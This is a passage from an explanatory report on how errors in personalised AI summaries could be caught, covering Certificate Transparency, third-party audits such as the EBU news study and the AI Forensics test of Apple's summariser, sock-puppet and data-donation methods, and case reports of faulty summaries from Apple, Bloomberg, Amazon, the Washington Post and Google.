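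Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that makes such a certificate much harder to hide. A log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, and many browsers reject certificates that don't have timestamps from at least two logs. To fool those browsers, the impostor needs a certificate that appears in the public logs, where the bank can search for certificates in its name that it never requested.

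The operator of a log could also cheat, by removing an entry or showing the bank a different list. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes how the current version of the system guards against this. The log computes a checksum for every entry, then repeatedly combines the checksums in pairs until a single one represents the whole list. The operator signs this final checksum. Changing any entry would change it, and about 20 intermediate checksums are enough to prove that a particular certificate is in a list of a million.

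These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two separate lists, each consistent with itself, and showing one to the bank and the other to the victims. People can catch this only by comparing their signed checksums. An honest log gives the same checksum for any two lists of the same length, so a mismatch proves misconduct. Laurie and colleagues don't specify how people should make the comparison, and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

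This test would not work for a public log of AI explanations. Two patients who compared the checksums of their explanations would learn only that the explanations differ, which they would expect anyway. Nor does anyone have a list of correct explanations to check the log against, as the bank does for the certificates it requested. Publishing the explanations could also reveal what patients had asked about their health.

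### The wider argument about common ground

Some writers worry less about individual errors than about the effect on a society whose members no longer read the same things. In a 2024 opinion piece for Scientific American, *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu imagine a personal AI that finds information for each user and repackages it to suit that user's tastes and knowledge. An Ohio State football fan would get articles written for him alone, and his understanding of the sport wouldn't fully match even another Ohio State fan's. Bergstrom and Ogbunu call this a "private Truman Show", after the film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme. They expect people who live like this to be unable to make good collective decisions.

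*Filter Babel* (Sarkar, 2026), a thought experiment by a Microsoft researcher, takes the idea further. In it, a woman called Maya hears a colleague mention a documentary about the 1996 Everest disaster. She has seen one too, but an AI system made hers for her. She wonders whether they saw the same film, but doesn't ask. Sarkar suggests that if people attach words to experiences nobody else has had, the words may come to mean different things to each of them. AI systems could translate between these private languages well enough to keep a conversation going, and so hide that people no longer understand each other.

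This matters for checking because people usually have to notice a disagreement before they can settle it. If the patient and the insurer with the slanted versions of the trial wrote to each other directly, one might mention a figure that surprised the other. In Maya's world, assistants rewrite messages for both the sender and the recipient, and could remove whatever would have caused the surprise.

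These are predictions, and the evidence so far doesn't show people giving up shared texts. Chopra and colleagues' news readers, for example, still spent much of their time in the regular version when they could choose a political one. An AI summary also differs from Maya's films because it has a source that other people can read. The argument applies better to explanations with no identifiable source, because their readers have no common text to return to. Sarkar thinks researchers could eventually test his version of the argument by pairing long-term users of personalised media, letting an AI system mediate their conversations, and seeing whether both people draw the same conclusions from a conversation.

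Sarkar also concedes that personalisation could make people better at judging information. An AI tutor could show a reader conflicting evidence, ask her to work out where a claim came from, and choose exercises that target her blind spots. He thinks this could, in principle, do more for citizens' judgement than broadcasting did. A tutor would raise q in the formula. An increase from 0.001 to 0.01 would raise the chance that somebody reports an error in 100 private versions from 9.5% to 63%. More importantly, more patients would be able to protect themselves, which matters when a report corrects only one copy.

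Sarkar sees a possible conflict of interest if the system that writes the content also trains people to evaluate it. A provider might be willing to teach patients to distrust bad websites, but it has less reason to teach them what its own summaries tend to leave out. Universities, libraries and journalists could do the teaching instead, though Sarkar warns that they would have to compete for the attention and trust of people who spend most of their time with private media.

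It may be enough for part of each text to be the same for every reader. Sarkar proposes that AI systems base some of their output on publicly auditable "seeds", so that many users occasionally get the same output, although he accepts that they may still understand it differently. Milano and colleagues suggest showing some targeted adverts to people outside the target group. For the trial, an assistant could begin every explanation with the same two sentences about relapses and serious side effects, and tailor only the rest. Patients could compare those sentences word for word, and the trial's investigators could check them once for everyone.

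### Errors that versions have in common

Private versions may be easier to check than the calculations about readers suggest. One model may write all 10,000 explanations from similar instructions, so they will tend to contain the same kinds of errors, and checking a sample can reveal a lot about the rest.

This is a strong reply. In the earlier example, 100 of the 10,000 private versions contained the error, and there was a 9.5% chance that at least one of their readers would report it. Suppose an auditor checks 299 versions at random and recognises the error in 74% of those that contain it, the rate at which people with the full article caught wrong answers in Irons and colleagues' experiment. She has about an 89% chance of finding the error at least once. A few days of careful checking would therefore be far more likely to reveal it than thousands of readers who rarely complain. The provider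 could then prevent the error in every later version, however each was worded, by changing the assistant's instructions.

But the auditor needs a sample of what users received, or a convincing imitation of it, and she will find only the errors common enough to appear in that sample. Two patients using the same model may have different saved memories and settings, and Asgari and colleagues' results show how much a model's errors can depend on its setup. She can therefore learn a good deal from a sample about faults in the model, but much less about faults that appear only with unusual profiles. The experiments with tailored texts don't establish how common those faults are.

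### A machine check for every copy

Software could check every version, including those seen by very small groups of readers. Milano and colleagues doubted in 2021 that software could replace human judgement in reviewing content. Language models have improved greatly since then, so this objection is now much weaker for invented claims and contradictions.

However, one checker's checks of different copies aren't independent, so the formula's assumption fails here too. If the checker looks only for unsupported claims, its q for the missing side effects is zero, and repeating the check won't help. A different checker, or a person who knows the trial, might still notice the omission.

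Someone also has to decide what the checker looks for. Milano and colleagues point out that automatic monitoring gives this decision to the platform, the regulator or both, although the public's idea of what is harmful changes over time. With a leaflet, a patients' group can argue that tiredness matters as much as relapses, and point to the sentence that omits it. With private versions, the provider may choose the list of important points and run the check itself. Even if the provider could use verified computation to prove which check it ran, outsiders would still have to judge whether the check was any good.

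Readers could instead run another company's checker on their own devices, which would remove the conflict of interest and keep their questions private. But the results would also stay private. If the checker flagged the same error for ten patients, each would know only about the error in their own explanation, and nobody would know it had recurred.

### Published texts that nobody checks

The comparison with a leaflet assumes that people check leaflets. If each reader had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting an error, the chance that at least one of 10,000 readers would report it is about 1%. Errors in private versions would be even less likely to be reported, but neither format would offer much protection.

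Scientific papers show how serious this problem can be. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found problematic images in 243 articles about a type of bleeding around the brain. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of these articles and retracted 19, but 46 of the corrections and 16 of the retractions resulted from this investigation. Without it, only 12 of the 243 articles, or about 5%, would have been corrected or retracted, even though anyone with access could have looked at the images.

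So publication alone led to very few corrections. It did let a team that hadn't been among the original readers examine the images years later and tell editors exactly which ones looked wrong. About 70% of the articles still hadn't been corrected or retracted, so finding an error in a fixed text doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

Certificate Transparency has had a similar failure. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the certification authority Fina issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. All 12 were in public logs. Cloudflare runs a service that alerts customers to new certificates, but it didn't raise alerts for certificates issued to internet addresses, and Cloudflare had not turned on alerts for all of its own domains.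 Outsiders noticed the certificates in September 2025. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, told a public mailing list that three of them were still valid.

Cloudflare had misjudged two private reports before its staff noticed a public one. Within a day of the public report, Fina had revoked every certificate still valid. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, but called the discovery lucky, because most of the software that uses this address doesn't require certificates to be in a log. The log entries had gone unnoticed for more than 18 months but were still there to be checked.

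Public reports may also be more effective than private ones in science. Brookes (2014), in *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, compared 274 papers whose data had been questioned publicly online with 223 whose data had been questioned only in private. Journals and authors took more corrective action on the publicly discussed papers. Publicity may not have caused all the difference, since people may have chosen to publicise the clearest cases. A patient who objects to an explanation inside a chat makes a private report, and other patients who received the same error cannot add their names to it.

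## Outside audits of deployed assistants and summarisers

Objections made inside a chat reach only the provider, so outsiders who want to know how often an assistant misrepresents its sources have to collect its output and check it themselves. A *third-party audit* is a check by someone other than the provider or the reader. To check whether a private version is faithful, the auditor needs the text the reader received and its source, and usually only the reader and the provider have both.

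Auditors have obtained output from assistants in five ways.

| How the auditor gets the output | Does she have the source? | Does a real reader's profile shape the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Puts common questions to a live product | Sometimes, through links in the answer | No, except perhaps the tester's own |
| Sends texts to a model through developer access | Yes, because she supplies it | No |
| Creates a simulated user | Yes, if she supplies it | No, only an invented one |
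| Recruits users to ask her questions | Yes, if she supplies it | Yes |
| Collects users' past conversations | Only if it survives in the record | Yes |

### Common questions put to live products

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest audits of live assistants. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some broadcasters added their own. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

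Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant problem. Significant sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Significant accuracy problems, meaning errors that could materially mislead the reader, affected 20%.

The sourcing figure comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because the journalists judged whether an answer's sources supported its claims. But it also includes answers that cited no sources. Much of the figure comes from Gemini, which had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 18% for the other three assistants combined.

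On the general question about accuracy, journalists found serious inaccuracies in 14% of Gemini's answers, the lowest rate of the four assistants, and in 20% of ChatGPT's, the highest. Because Gemini was also the worst at showing where its claims came from, these results are another reason to measure faithfulness and factual accuracy separately.

Quotations are easier to check for faithfulness, because anyone with the source can see whether the words match. Journalists found a serious problem with the quotations in 12% of the roughly 1,050 answers that contained them. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes, presented the jokes as fact and added words to a quotation. The link it gave led to a video from a British newspaper that contained none of this.

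The broadcasters have an interest in the results, since they compete with assistants for readers and want more control over how assistants use their work. But the journalists knew the stories well, and project teams rechecked every serious problem they reported. The rechecking would have removed many false alarms but done less to catch errors the journalists missed.

The error rates also depend on the questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a serious problem, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants have changed too, so the 45% is a poor guide to assistants in late 2026. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and the share of answers that the BBC rated as having a serious problem had already fallen from 51% in its first study to 37%.

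How much we can learn from the audit about private versions depends on whose accounts the testers used. They used free products with default settings and started a new chat for each question. It's unclear from the published method whether they were logged in or whether the assistants had any memory of them, so a tester's own history may have influenced some answers. The testers also began each prompt by asking the assistant to use their broadcaster's sources, which few ordinary readers would do.

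The audit therefore shows roughly what an assistant gives a reader it has little information about, which is useful for finding faults that affect everyone. If Gemini often cites pages that don't support its claims, it probably does so for readers with long histories too. But the audit can't reveal errors that occur only with certain reader profiles, because the testers didn't vary the profile.

The audit of 41,331 browser summaries mentioned at the start had more favourable results than the EBU's, and its title calls the browsers "broadly accurate". One likely reason is that a browser summarises the page already on the screen, whereas the assistants in the EBU's audit had to find their sources first. The browser results are therefore probably the better guide when a patient pastes in a trial paper, and the EBU's when she asks a question without providing a source.

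### Texts sent through developer access

Many companies let software developers send text to a model without going through the app that ordinary users see. An auditor with this access can write her own sources and test the model on thousands of them.

Apple Intelligence summarises notifications, messages and emails on iPhones, iPads and Macs. *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit by the non-profit AI Forensics, tested the model behind it. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the auditors wrote 200 fictional news stories, made four versions of each with characters of different ethnicities, and had the model summarise every version ten times. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when the character was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian.

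Any one of these summaries could be faithful, since a short summary may reasonably keep or drop a person's ethnicity. The skew appears only when someone compares many summaries of matching texts, so phone owners could not discover it by checking their own notifications against the original messages.

In a second test, the auditors wrote more than 70,000 short texts about two people with different jobs, using a pronoun that could refer to either. A faithful summary would have left this open, but 77% of the summaries assigned the pronoun to one of the two. About two-thirds of these unsupported assignments, or about half of all the summaries, followed gender stereotypes, such as reading "she" as the nurse or "he" as the surgeon, and the rest went against them.

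The third test used 900 ambiguous texts about other social traits. The summaries invented a connection 15% of the time, and 72% of these inventions matched a common prejudice. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive, but it was unclear which. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size, invented connections in only 6% of cases, so a small model can make this mistake less often.

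AI Forensics wrote these texts to be ambiguous. The rates would be much lower for ordinary messages that say clearly who did what, and nobody outside Apple knows how often people receive ambiguous ones like these.

The auditors could not access real notifications because the model runs on the phone, the summary appears only on the owner's screen, and the source is often a private message. An auditor would need the owner to hand over both texts, and the sender might object. Apple had already turned off summaries for news apps after some false ones became public, but The Decoder points out that this did not address errors in personal messages.

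If Apple doesn't tailor these summaries to their readers, the audit's results could apply fairly well to real phones. A version can be private without being personalised, and the same faults would then appear on everyone's phone. But the notification feature may give the model different instructions than the auditors did, which could make its summaries better or worse.

### Whether the results carry over to the app

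Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, tested how well API results predict what an app does. An API (application programming interface) lets developers' software communicate with a model. They put identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the API and the ordinary chat website. They sent the two requests within seconds of each other, opened a new chat for every question, repeated everything five times, and turned off memory and chat history.

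On average, answers through the API were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those through the website. They were also slightly more consistent. When the same system was asked the same question twice, both answers were right or both were wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% through the website.

Some individual gaps were much larger than these averages. On WinoGrande, a benchmark that asks which of two people or things a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower through the website than through the API. AI Forensics tested something similar with its ambiguous pronouns, so an auditor should be careful about applying such results to an app. In some other cases, the website scored higher than the API.

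Wang, Baumann and colleagues tested whether copying an app's settings would remove the difference between the API and the website. For five systems, they added publicly circulated copies of the system prompt to their API requests. This made the API's consistency similar to the website's, but the average accuracy gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the randomness of the output or the amount of reasoning didn't reliably help either. The copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, but an outside auditor would have the same problem.

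The researchers couldn't confirm that the API and the website ran the same model, because companies don't generally reveal this. If the models differed, part of the gap would come from that difference rather than from the app. That would explain the result but wouldn't help an auditor much, because she doesn't know which model the app uses either.

Systems' rankings on the API only partly matched their rankings on the website, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But many of the systems were nearly tied, so small changes could reorder them. On one benchmark, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On another, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96. Testing through the API can therefore tell a very bad system from a very good one, but it can't settle which of two similar assistants is better.

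None of the benchmarks involved summarising a text, so the size of the gap for faithfulness is unknown. A hospital that tests an assistant through an API should repeat at least some of its tests in the app its patients will use. Even then, it would be testing an app without memory, as these researchers did, so it would learn nothing about the effects of personalisation.

### Simulated users

To see how an assistant adapts to its readers, an auditor has to present it with a user. A *sock puppet* is a simulated user that an auditor creates to see what a system shows that kind of person.

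Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, used a sock puppet to audit ten AI assistants that people can add to the Chrome browser. The sock puppet was a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding. They revealed these traits through searches, by visiting web pages, or by having the assistant summarise those pages. Then they asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about him, and asked it to suggest three holiday activities. They counted the suggestions as personalised if any involved horses. Horse riding was a good choice of hobby because an assistant that knew nothing about him would be much more likely to suggest hiking. They also ran a control in which they revealed none of his traits.

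In the search tests, four of the ten assistants picked up all five of the test user's traits (location, age, gender, wealth and interests) and used what they had learned, even in a new browser tab. Two showed no strong signs of profiling or personalisation. The researchers also recorded the data leaving the browser and found that assistants often sent the contents of open pages, including pages with medical or student records, to their own servers. An audit like this can reveal some of what goes into a reader profile, which someone reading only the answers would have to guess.

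Vekaria and colleagues used summaries to teach the assistants about the reader, but didn't check whether the summaries were faithful to the pages. An auditor could easily add that check by creating accounts for a nurse, an anxious patient and a user with no history, asking for an explanation of the same trial paper from each, and comparing all three explanations with the paper. She would know the source and the profile exactly, and wouldn't have to read anyone's private conversations. If she suspected that an assistant gave one kind of reader unfaithful explanations, she could create as many accounts of that kind as she needed.

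However, a sock puppet has only the traits its creator thought of, so the auditor still has to guess which readers an assistant fails. It is also hard to ensure that a puppet starts with no history. Some assistants accepted only Google or Apple accounts, so the researchers had to reuse one and delete its history each time. They acknowledge that the companies may have kept data about it.

An assistant may respond differently to a sock-puppet account with a few invented facts than to a real account with years of use. Auditors would need to compare its responses to both to find out.

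### Recruited users

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, compared the answers people get in their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts with the answers the same models give through the API. They recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, who pasted 13 prompts into their accounts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or restaurants, two were college-medicine questions from a benchmark of general knowledge and problem solving, and two were about ethics. The researchers sent the same prompts through the API as stateless calls, in which the model has no memory of earlier exchanges.

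Real users got much more varied answers than the stateless model gave. When asked to name companies that the user might like, the stateless model recommended Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in real accounts. On one medical question, the real accounts produced all four possible answers, only one of which was correct. The researchers had picked questions on which the models wavered, so this is weak evidence of how often personalisation leads to a wrong answer.

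They also built three kinds of sock puppet from the same models. Two had chat histories from a public collection of conversations, one chosen at random and the other for relevance to the question. The third had a short invented profile, such as that of a retired person with eight grandchildren. The puppets with histories generally gave less varied recommendations than real accounts, while those with profiles tended to give more varied ones. An auditor could therefore underestimate or overestimate how much an assistant tailors its output, depending on how she builds her puppets. *Personalization Double Binds*, a companion paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues that used the same field method, concludes that simulated studies misrepresent how much personalisation happens in practice.

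In a further test, ten simulated users each asked the models 514 benchmark questions. The models' scores varied more across users than across repeated stateless runs, and the range was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Gemini scored lower with every simulated user than in any stateless run. This is some evidence that giving a model information about the user can make it less accurate, though the users were invented and the questions were unrelated to them.

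Wang, Ho and Koyejo compared real accounts on an app with stateless calls through an API, so the two groups differed in both personalisation and means of access. A later study of chat interfaces by Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that the app and the API gave different results even with memory turned off. Part of the fall from 93% to 35% may therefore come from the app rather than from personalisation. To separate the two effects, each participant could ask every question twice, once with memory and once without.

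Copying answers by hand introduces errors. Wang, Ho and Koyejo checked 50 of the links that participants had submitted as proof of their chats. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the other 32, 27 followed the instructions, four included earlier conversation that they shouldn't have, and one had substantively incorrect content. That is accurate enough for estimating how varied recommendations are, but one bad record in 32 could obscure a 1% error rate in the answers themselves.

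Recruitment limits what such a study can show about ordinary users. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Some didn't want to create or log in to an account, and others lost patience with slow chatbots. The researchers kept to 13 prompts because people in pilot tests gave up on longer surveys. They also told participants to turn personalisation on, so the sample may include people who normally leave it off. However, 68% of the active ChatGPT users didn't know the memory feature existed, so they are unlikely to have turned it off.

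Other researchers can't fully recheck the results because Wang, Beeghly and colleagues released the lists of recommendations but not the chatbots' full answers to these prompts. They withheld the answers because many mentioned personal details to justify a suggestion. An explanation of a trial paper that refers to the patient's own condition would raise the same problem, so the explanations most affected by a reader's profile may be the hardest to publish.

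The study also measured answers to questions, which had no source to be faithful to, and varied recommendations aren't a fault in themselves. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are no longer current. The method is more valuable than the numbers, because an auditor can choose the prompt and still collect what an assistant writes for real people. If the prompt included a trial paper, the auditor would also have the source to check the output against.

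### Donated conversations

All the methods so far use questions that an auditor chose. *Data donation*, in which users give researchers copies of what a system showed them, captures questions people asked for their own reasons.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, collected the histories of 300 ChatGPT users. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and shared it with the researchers for a small payment. The collection contains about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, each with the user's message, the answer, the time and the model used. Most people probably didn't expect a researcher to read their messages, which makes the conversations more natural than survey prompts. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, so such a collection should contain many explanations of the kind that matter most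 to patients.

The donors were not typical users. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded occasional ChatGPT users. About 61% of the donors were men, and only four of the 300 were 65 or older, although older people often have the most medical letters to decipher. People with embarrassing or painful conversations may also have been less willing to donate. If an assistant makes more errors for newcomers, older people or people in distress, an error rate measured on these conversations could easily be too low.

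Protecting the donors' privacy also makes the research harder to check. The researchers didn't collect the file of profile details, such as names and phone numbers, but conversations can still identify a person. The researchers therefore keep the data on secure servers, don't share it with third parties, and plan to delete it within three years of finishing the project. These precautions are sensible for people's health questions, but they prevent another team from rereading an explanation and disputing the verdict on it, as someone could with a hospital leaflet.

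To check a donated summary, the researchers also need its source, and whether they have it depends on how the user supplied it. If a patient pasted a letter into the chat, the record contains the whole letter. If she uploaded a PDF, the researchers have it only if she also chose to donate her files, which earned her another $3. If she gave a link, the page may have changed since. If she just asked about a drug, there may never have been an identifiable source.

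Dash and colleagues faced this problem when checking the memories ChatGPT had saved about some of the same donors. A saved memory is a kind of private version, because the system condenses the user's messages into a note. They gave a model judge the user's history and asked whether each memory followed from it. The judge rated 77% of the memories as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

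Some of that 9% came from sources the judge couldn't see. For example, one user uploaded a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name as a memory. The judge rated the memory as unsupported because it hadn't seen the file, which probably contained the name. An auditor who doesn't have the source can easily mistake a faithful version for an invented one.

Other memories went beyond what the user had said. When a user asked for bands like Nirvana, the system stored the memory "User likes Nirvana". This is a reasonable guess, but the system could treat it as a fact in later conversations.

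Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in users' words. This figure seems to be the average share of a memory's words that appear anywhere in the user's history. Many words will match by chance over hundreds of conversations, so the judge's ratings are better evidence. Two of the researchers checked 50 of those ratings and agreed with the judge about 94% of the time.

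Of these audits, this one comes closest to measuring the faithfulness of private versions that real people received. But it covers short notes about the user, not explanations of someone else's text, and it measures whether the notes are supported but not how much they leave out.

### Auditing the versions that real readers get

None of the audits described here measured how faithful real private summaries and explanations are across a representative set of users. The EBU's journalists checked sources but not personalisation. Wang, Ho and Koyejo tested personalised accounts but gave them no source to summarise. Donated histories contain real summaries, but the researchers did not compare these with their source documents.

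A study could combine these methods. Suppose an auditor recruits 800 people and has each of them ask their own assistant to explain the same 13 trial papers, which gives her 10,400 explanations of known sources. As in the earlier example, suppose 2% of users get a serious error in 20% of their versions and everyone else gets none. About 16 participants would be affected, and each would get two or three explanations with serious errors on average. About 12 of them would get at least two.

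In a random sample from all users, these errors would look like isolated mistakes. Here, she would see a dozen people with repeated errors and nobody else with any. She could then look for what those people have in common, without guessing the group in advance. Even if she recognised only 74% of the errors, nine or ten people would still stand out. This is a strong argument for auditing with users instead of sampling unconnected output, but the method works only if she knows which explanations came from the same person.

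Checking a single detail in every explanation would take about 133 hours, at 46 seconds per explanation, and checking for omissions would take much longer. Software could do a first pass using a list of the points that each paper's investigators consider essential. Each participant would also need to repeat some requests with memory turned off, so that the auditor could distinguish the effects of personalisation from the assistant's ordinary errors.

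The auditor would still have to find participants who resemble the assistant's users. A survey panel that loses half its members before the end would not be good enough, and people who refuse to share their chats may get different explanations from those given to people who agree. A fixed set of papers would also leave out the letters, contracts and test results that people bring to assistants themselves. To check explanations of those, the auditor would need people who are willing to let a stranger read both their conversations and the original documents.

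## Case reports of how errors were found

People also notice errors in AI summaries by chance, without an audit, and tell others. Press and court reports from late 2024 to mid-2026 describe six such cases.

| What was wrong | Who noticed | Who had seen the same words | What outsiders could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's summaries of news alerts | Phone owners, some of them journalists | An unknown number of people | Screenshots |
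| Bloomberg's summaries of its articles | Unclear | Anyone who opened the article | Correction notes on the articles |
| Amazon's recap of the series *Fallout* | Fans | Anyone who played the recap | The recap, until Amazon removed it |
| The Washington Post's personalised podcasts | The newspaper's own staff | An unknown number of listeners | Leaked messages and test results |
| Google's answers about liver tests | A newspaper and medical experts | An unknown number of people | The newspaper's report, and Google itself for a while |
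| Google's answers about two publishers | The publishers | An unknown number of people | A court judgment that quotes the answers |

### Apple's notification summaries

In December 2024, Apple launched a feature in the UK that condenses the alerts waiting on an iPhone into one short summary. Within days, a summary of three BBC News alerts began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of a US health insurer, had not shot himself. The other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC complained to Apple and published a screenshot of the summary, but didn't say whose phone it came from.

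The BBC had a strong reason to complain, because the false headline appeared under its name, and it had the original alert for comparison. *The New York Times* had been in the same position about three weeks earlier, when an Apple summary of its alerts included "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. A journalist from another organisation, ProPublica, pointed out the mistake on social media, but the BBC couldn't verify his screenshot and *The New York Times* declined to comment. Such screenshots are hard to verify because they are easy to fake and nobody else can call up the same summary.

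More errors followed on 3 January 2025. One summary falsely said that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, before he had played in the final, and another falsely said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. AppleInsider reports that somebody told the BBC about them. According to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*, most people's summaries are probably unique, because each phone combines different alerts. But the same false phrase could appear on many phones if they all shortened the same headline, making it more likely to be noticed than a one-off error.

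Apple let users report summaries that worried them but didn't disclose how many had done so. It may not have known who received the false ones either, because each phone writes its own summaries, as Willison (2024) understands it in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

Apple didn't respond to the BBC's December complaint until January, when it promised to make clearer which text came from AI, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Later that month, after a Washington Post columnist had reported an error in a summary of his own newspaper's alerts, Apple switched the feature off for news and entertainment apps. This prevented further errors of the same kind, but the BBC's reports mention no correction sent to the phones that had displayed the false headlines.

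### Published summaries and recaps

Bloomberg began adding AI-written summaries to its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported when President Trump would announce tariffs on cars, but its summary was wrong about the timing of a broader set of tariffs.

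Bloomberg's public notes let outsiders count these errors, whoever first noticed them. With a Google search, The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 articles whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. One summary had wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. Some notes were less informative, and one gave only "inaccuracy" as the reason. A note warns everyone who opens the article later, but it doesn't reach earlier readers who never return.

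Bloomberg told *The New York Times* that removals were by far the exception. It also claimed that its journalists had full control over the tool, but *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they couldn't stop it from publishing errors. We can't calculate an error rate from three dozen corrections without knowing how many summaries Bloomberg published and how many errors it missed.

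Readers can catch errors in a published text without professional knowledge. In November 2025, Amazon announced AI-made recaps of earlier seasons for Prime Video. Thurrott reports that the recap for *Fallout*, a drama set after a nuclear war, dated flashbacks to the 1950s, though they are set in 2077. It also misrepresented a choice that one main character gives another in the final episode. Fans noticed the errors because they had seen the series, and they posted about them on Twitter and Reddit.

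Anyone could check the fans' claims by playing the same recap. According to TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault*, Amazon took it down on the Friday before the second season began on 17 December. Removing it protected new viewers but, unlike a Bloomberg note, didn't tell people who had already watched the recap what was wrong.

### The Washington Post's personalised podcasts

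In December 2025, the Washington Post began offering AI-made podcasts in its app, personalised using each listener's reading history. Listeners could also change the topics and the computer-generated hosts. The newspaper's head of product told Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, that one language model turned an article into a short script and a second checked the script for accuracy.

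The second model didn't catch everything. Within 48 hours, staff had found invented and misattributed quotations, and passages that presented a source's opinion as the newspaper's own. Tani (2025) made the errors public in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, drawing on internal messages and descriptions from people inside the Post. The report describes the kinds of errors but doesn't reproduce a faulty passage, so readers can't compare one with the original article.

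It's also unclear how many people heard each error, because the head of product's description fits two possibilities. If the system wrote one script per article and reused it, thousands of listeners might have heard the same invented quotation. If it wrote a new script for each listener, perhaps only one did.

A second leak showed that between 68% and 84% of the podcast scripts had failed to meet the newspaper's standards in three rounds of internal tests before release, according to Tani (2025), in *‘Iterate through’*. The testers were told to fail a script if they were in doubt, so the share with serious errors was probably lower. Still, a listener could not have estimated this failure rate from her own podcast. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were unlikely to help much, but the product team recommended releasing the podcasts with a warning that the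 tool could make errors.

The app advised listeners to "verify information" against the source material, which could protect only those who did. The newsroom union pointed out that the Post corrects errors in its stories, and asked why it should support a technology held to a lower standard.

These errors came to light quickly, even though the podcasts were personalised, because the people who knew the source articles best also had the app and the errors were common enough to turn up when they tried it. Any organisation that summarises its own work has this advantage. The investigators of the invented trial have no similar way to see what assistants tell patients.

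### Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that some of Google's AI Overviews on health could mislead people. One answered the question "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" without allowing for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that the British Liver Trust, a charity, also objected that the overviews did not warn that people with serious liver disease can have normal results.

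Google replied that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that, in many instances, the information was "not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. Google and the charity could both be right, because a list of numbers can match its sources and still reassure someone who needs treatment. The missing warning lowers the list's coverage, even if the sources support the numbers it includes.

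After the report, Google removed the overviews for that question and for a version that asked about "liver function tests". But a search for "lft reference range", which uses the common abbreviation, still produced an overview. According to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*, the reworded searches stopped producing overviews several hours after *The Guardian* published its article on the removals, though Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode.

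Removing an overview for one question protects only people who word the question in the same way. The British Liver Trust similarly objected that Google could switch off a single result without addressing the wider problem of AI Overviews on health. Some people who repeated their search got a late warning, because the top result was *The Guardian*'s article on the removals. Liver UK (2026) and other health charities have since asked the British government for safety standards and for monitoring of how AI-generated health information affects patients.

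People can also recognise false claims about themselves. Two publishing companies in Munich took Google to court over AI overviews that linked them to subscription scams. According to a detailed account of the judgment by PPC Land, a marketing news site, searches on 20 and 26 January 2026 produced overviews with different wording but much the same accusation. Both cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the publishers, and none of the cited pages connected them with the companies behind the scams.

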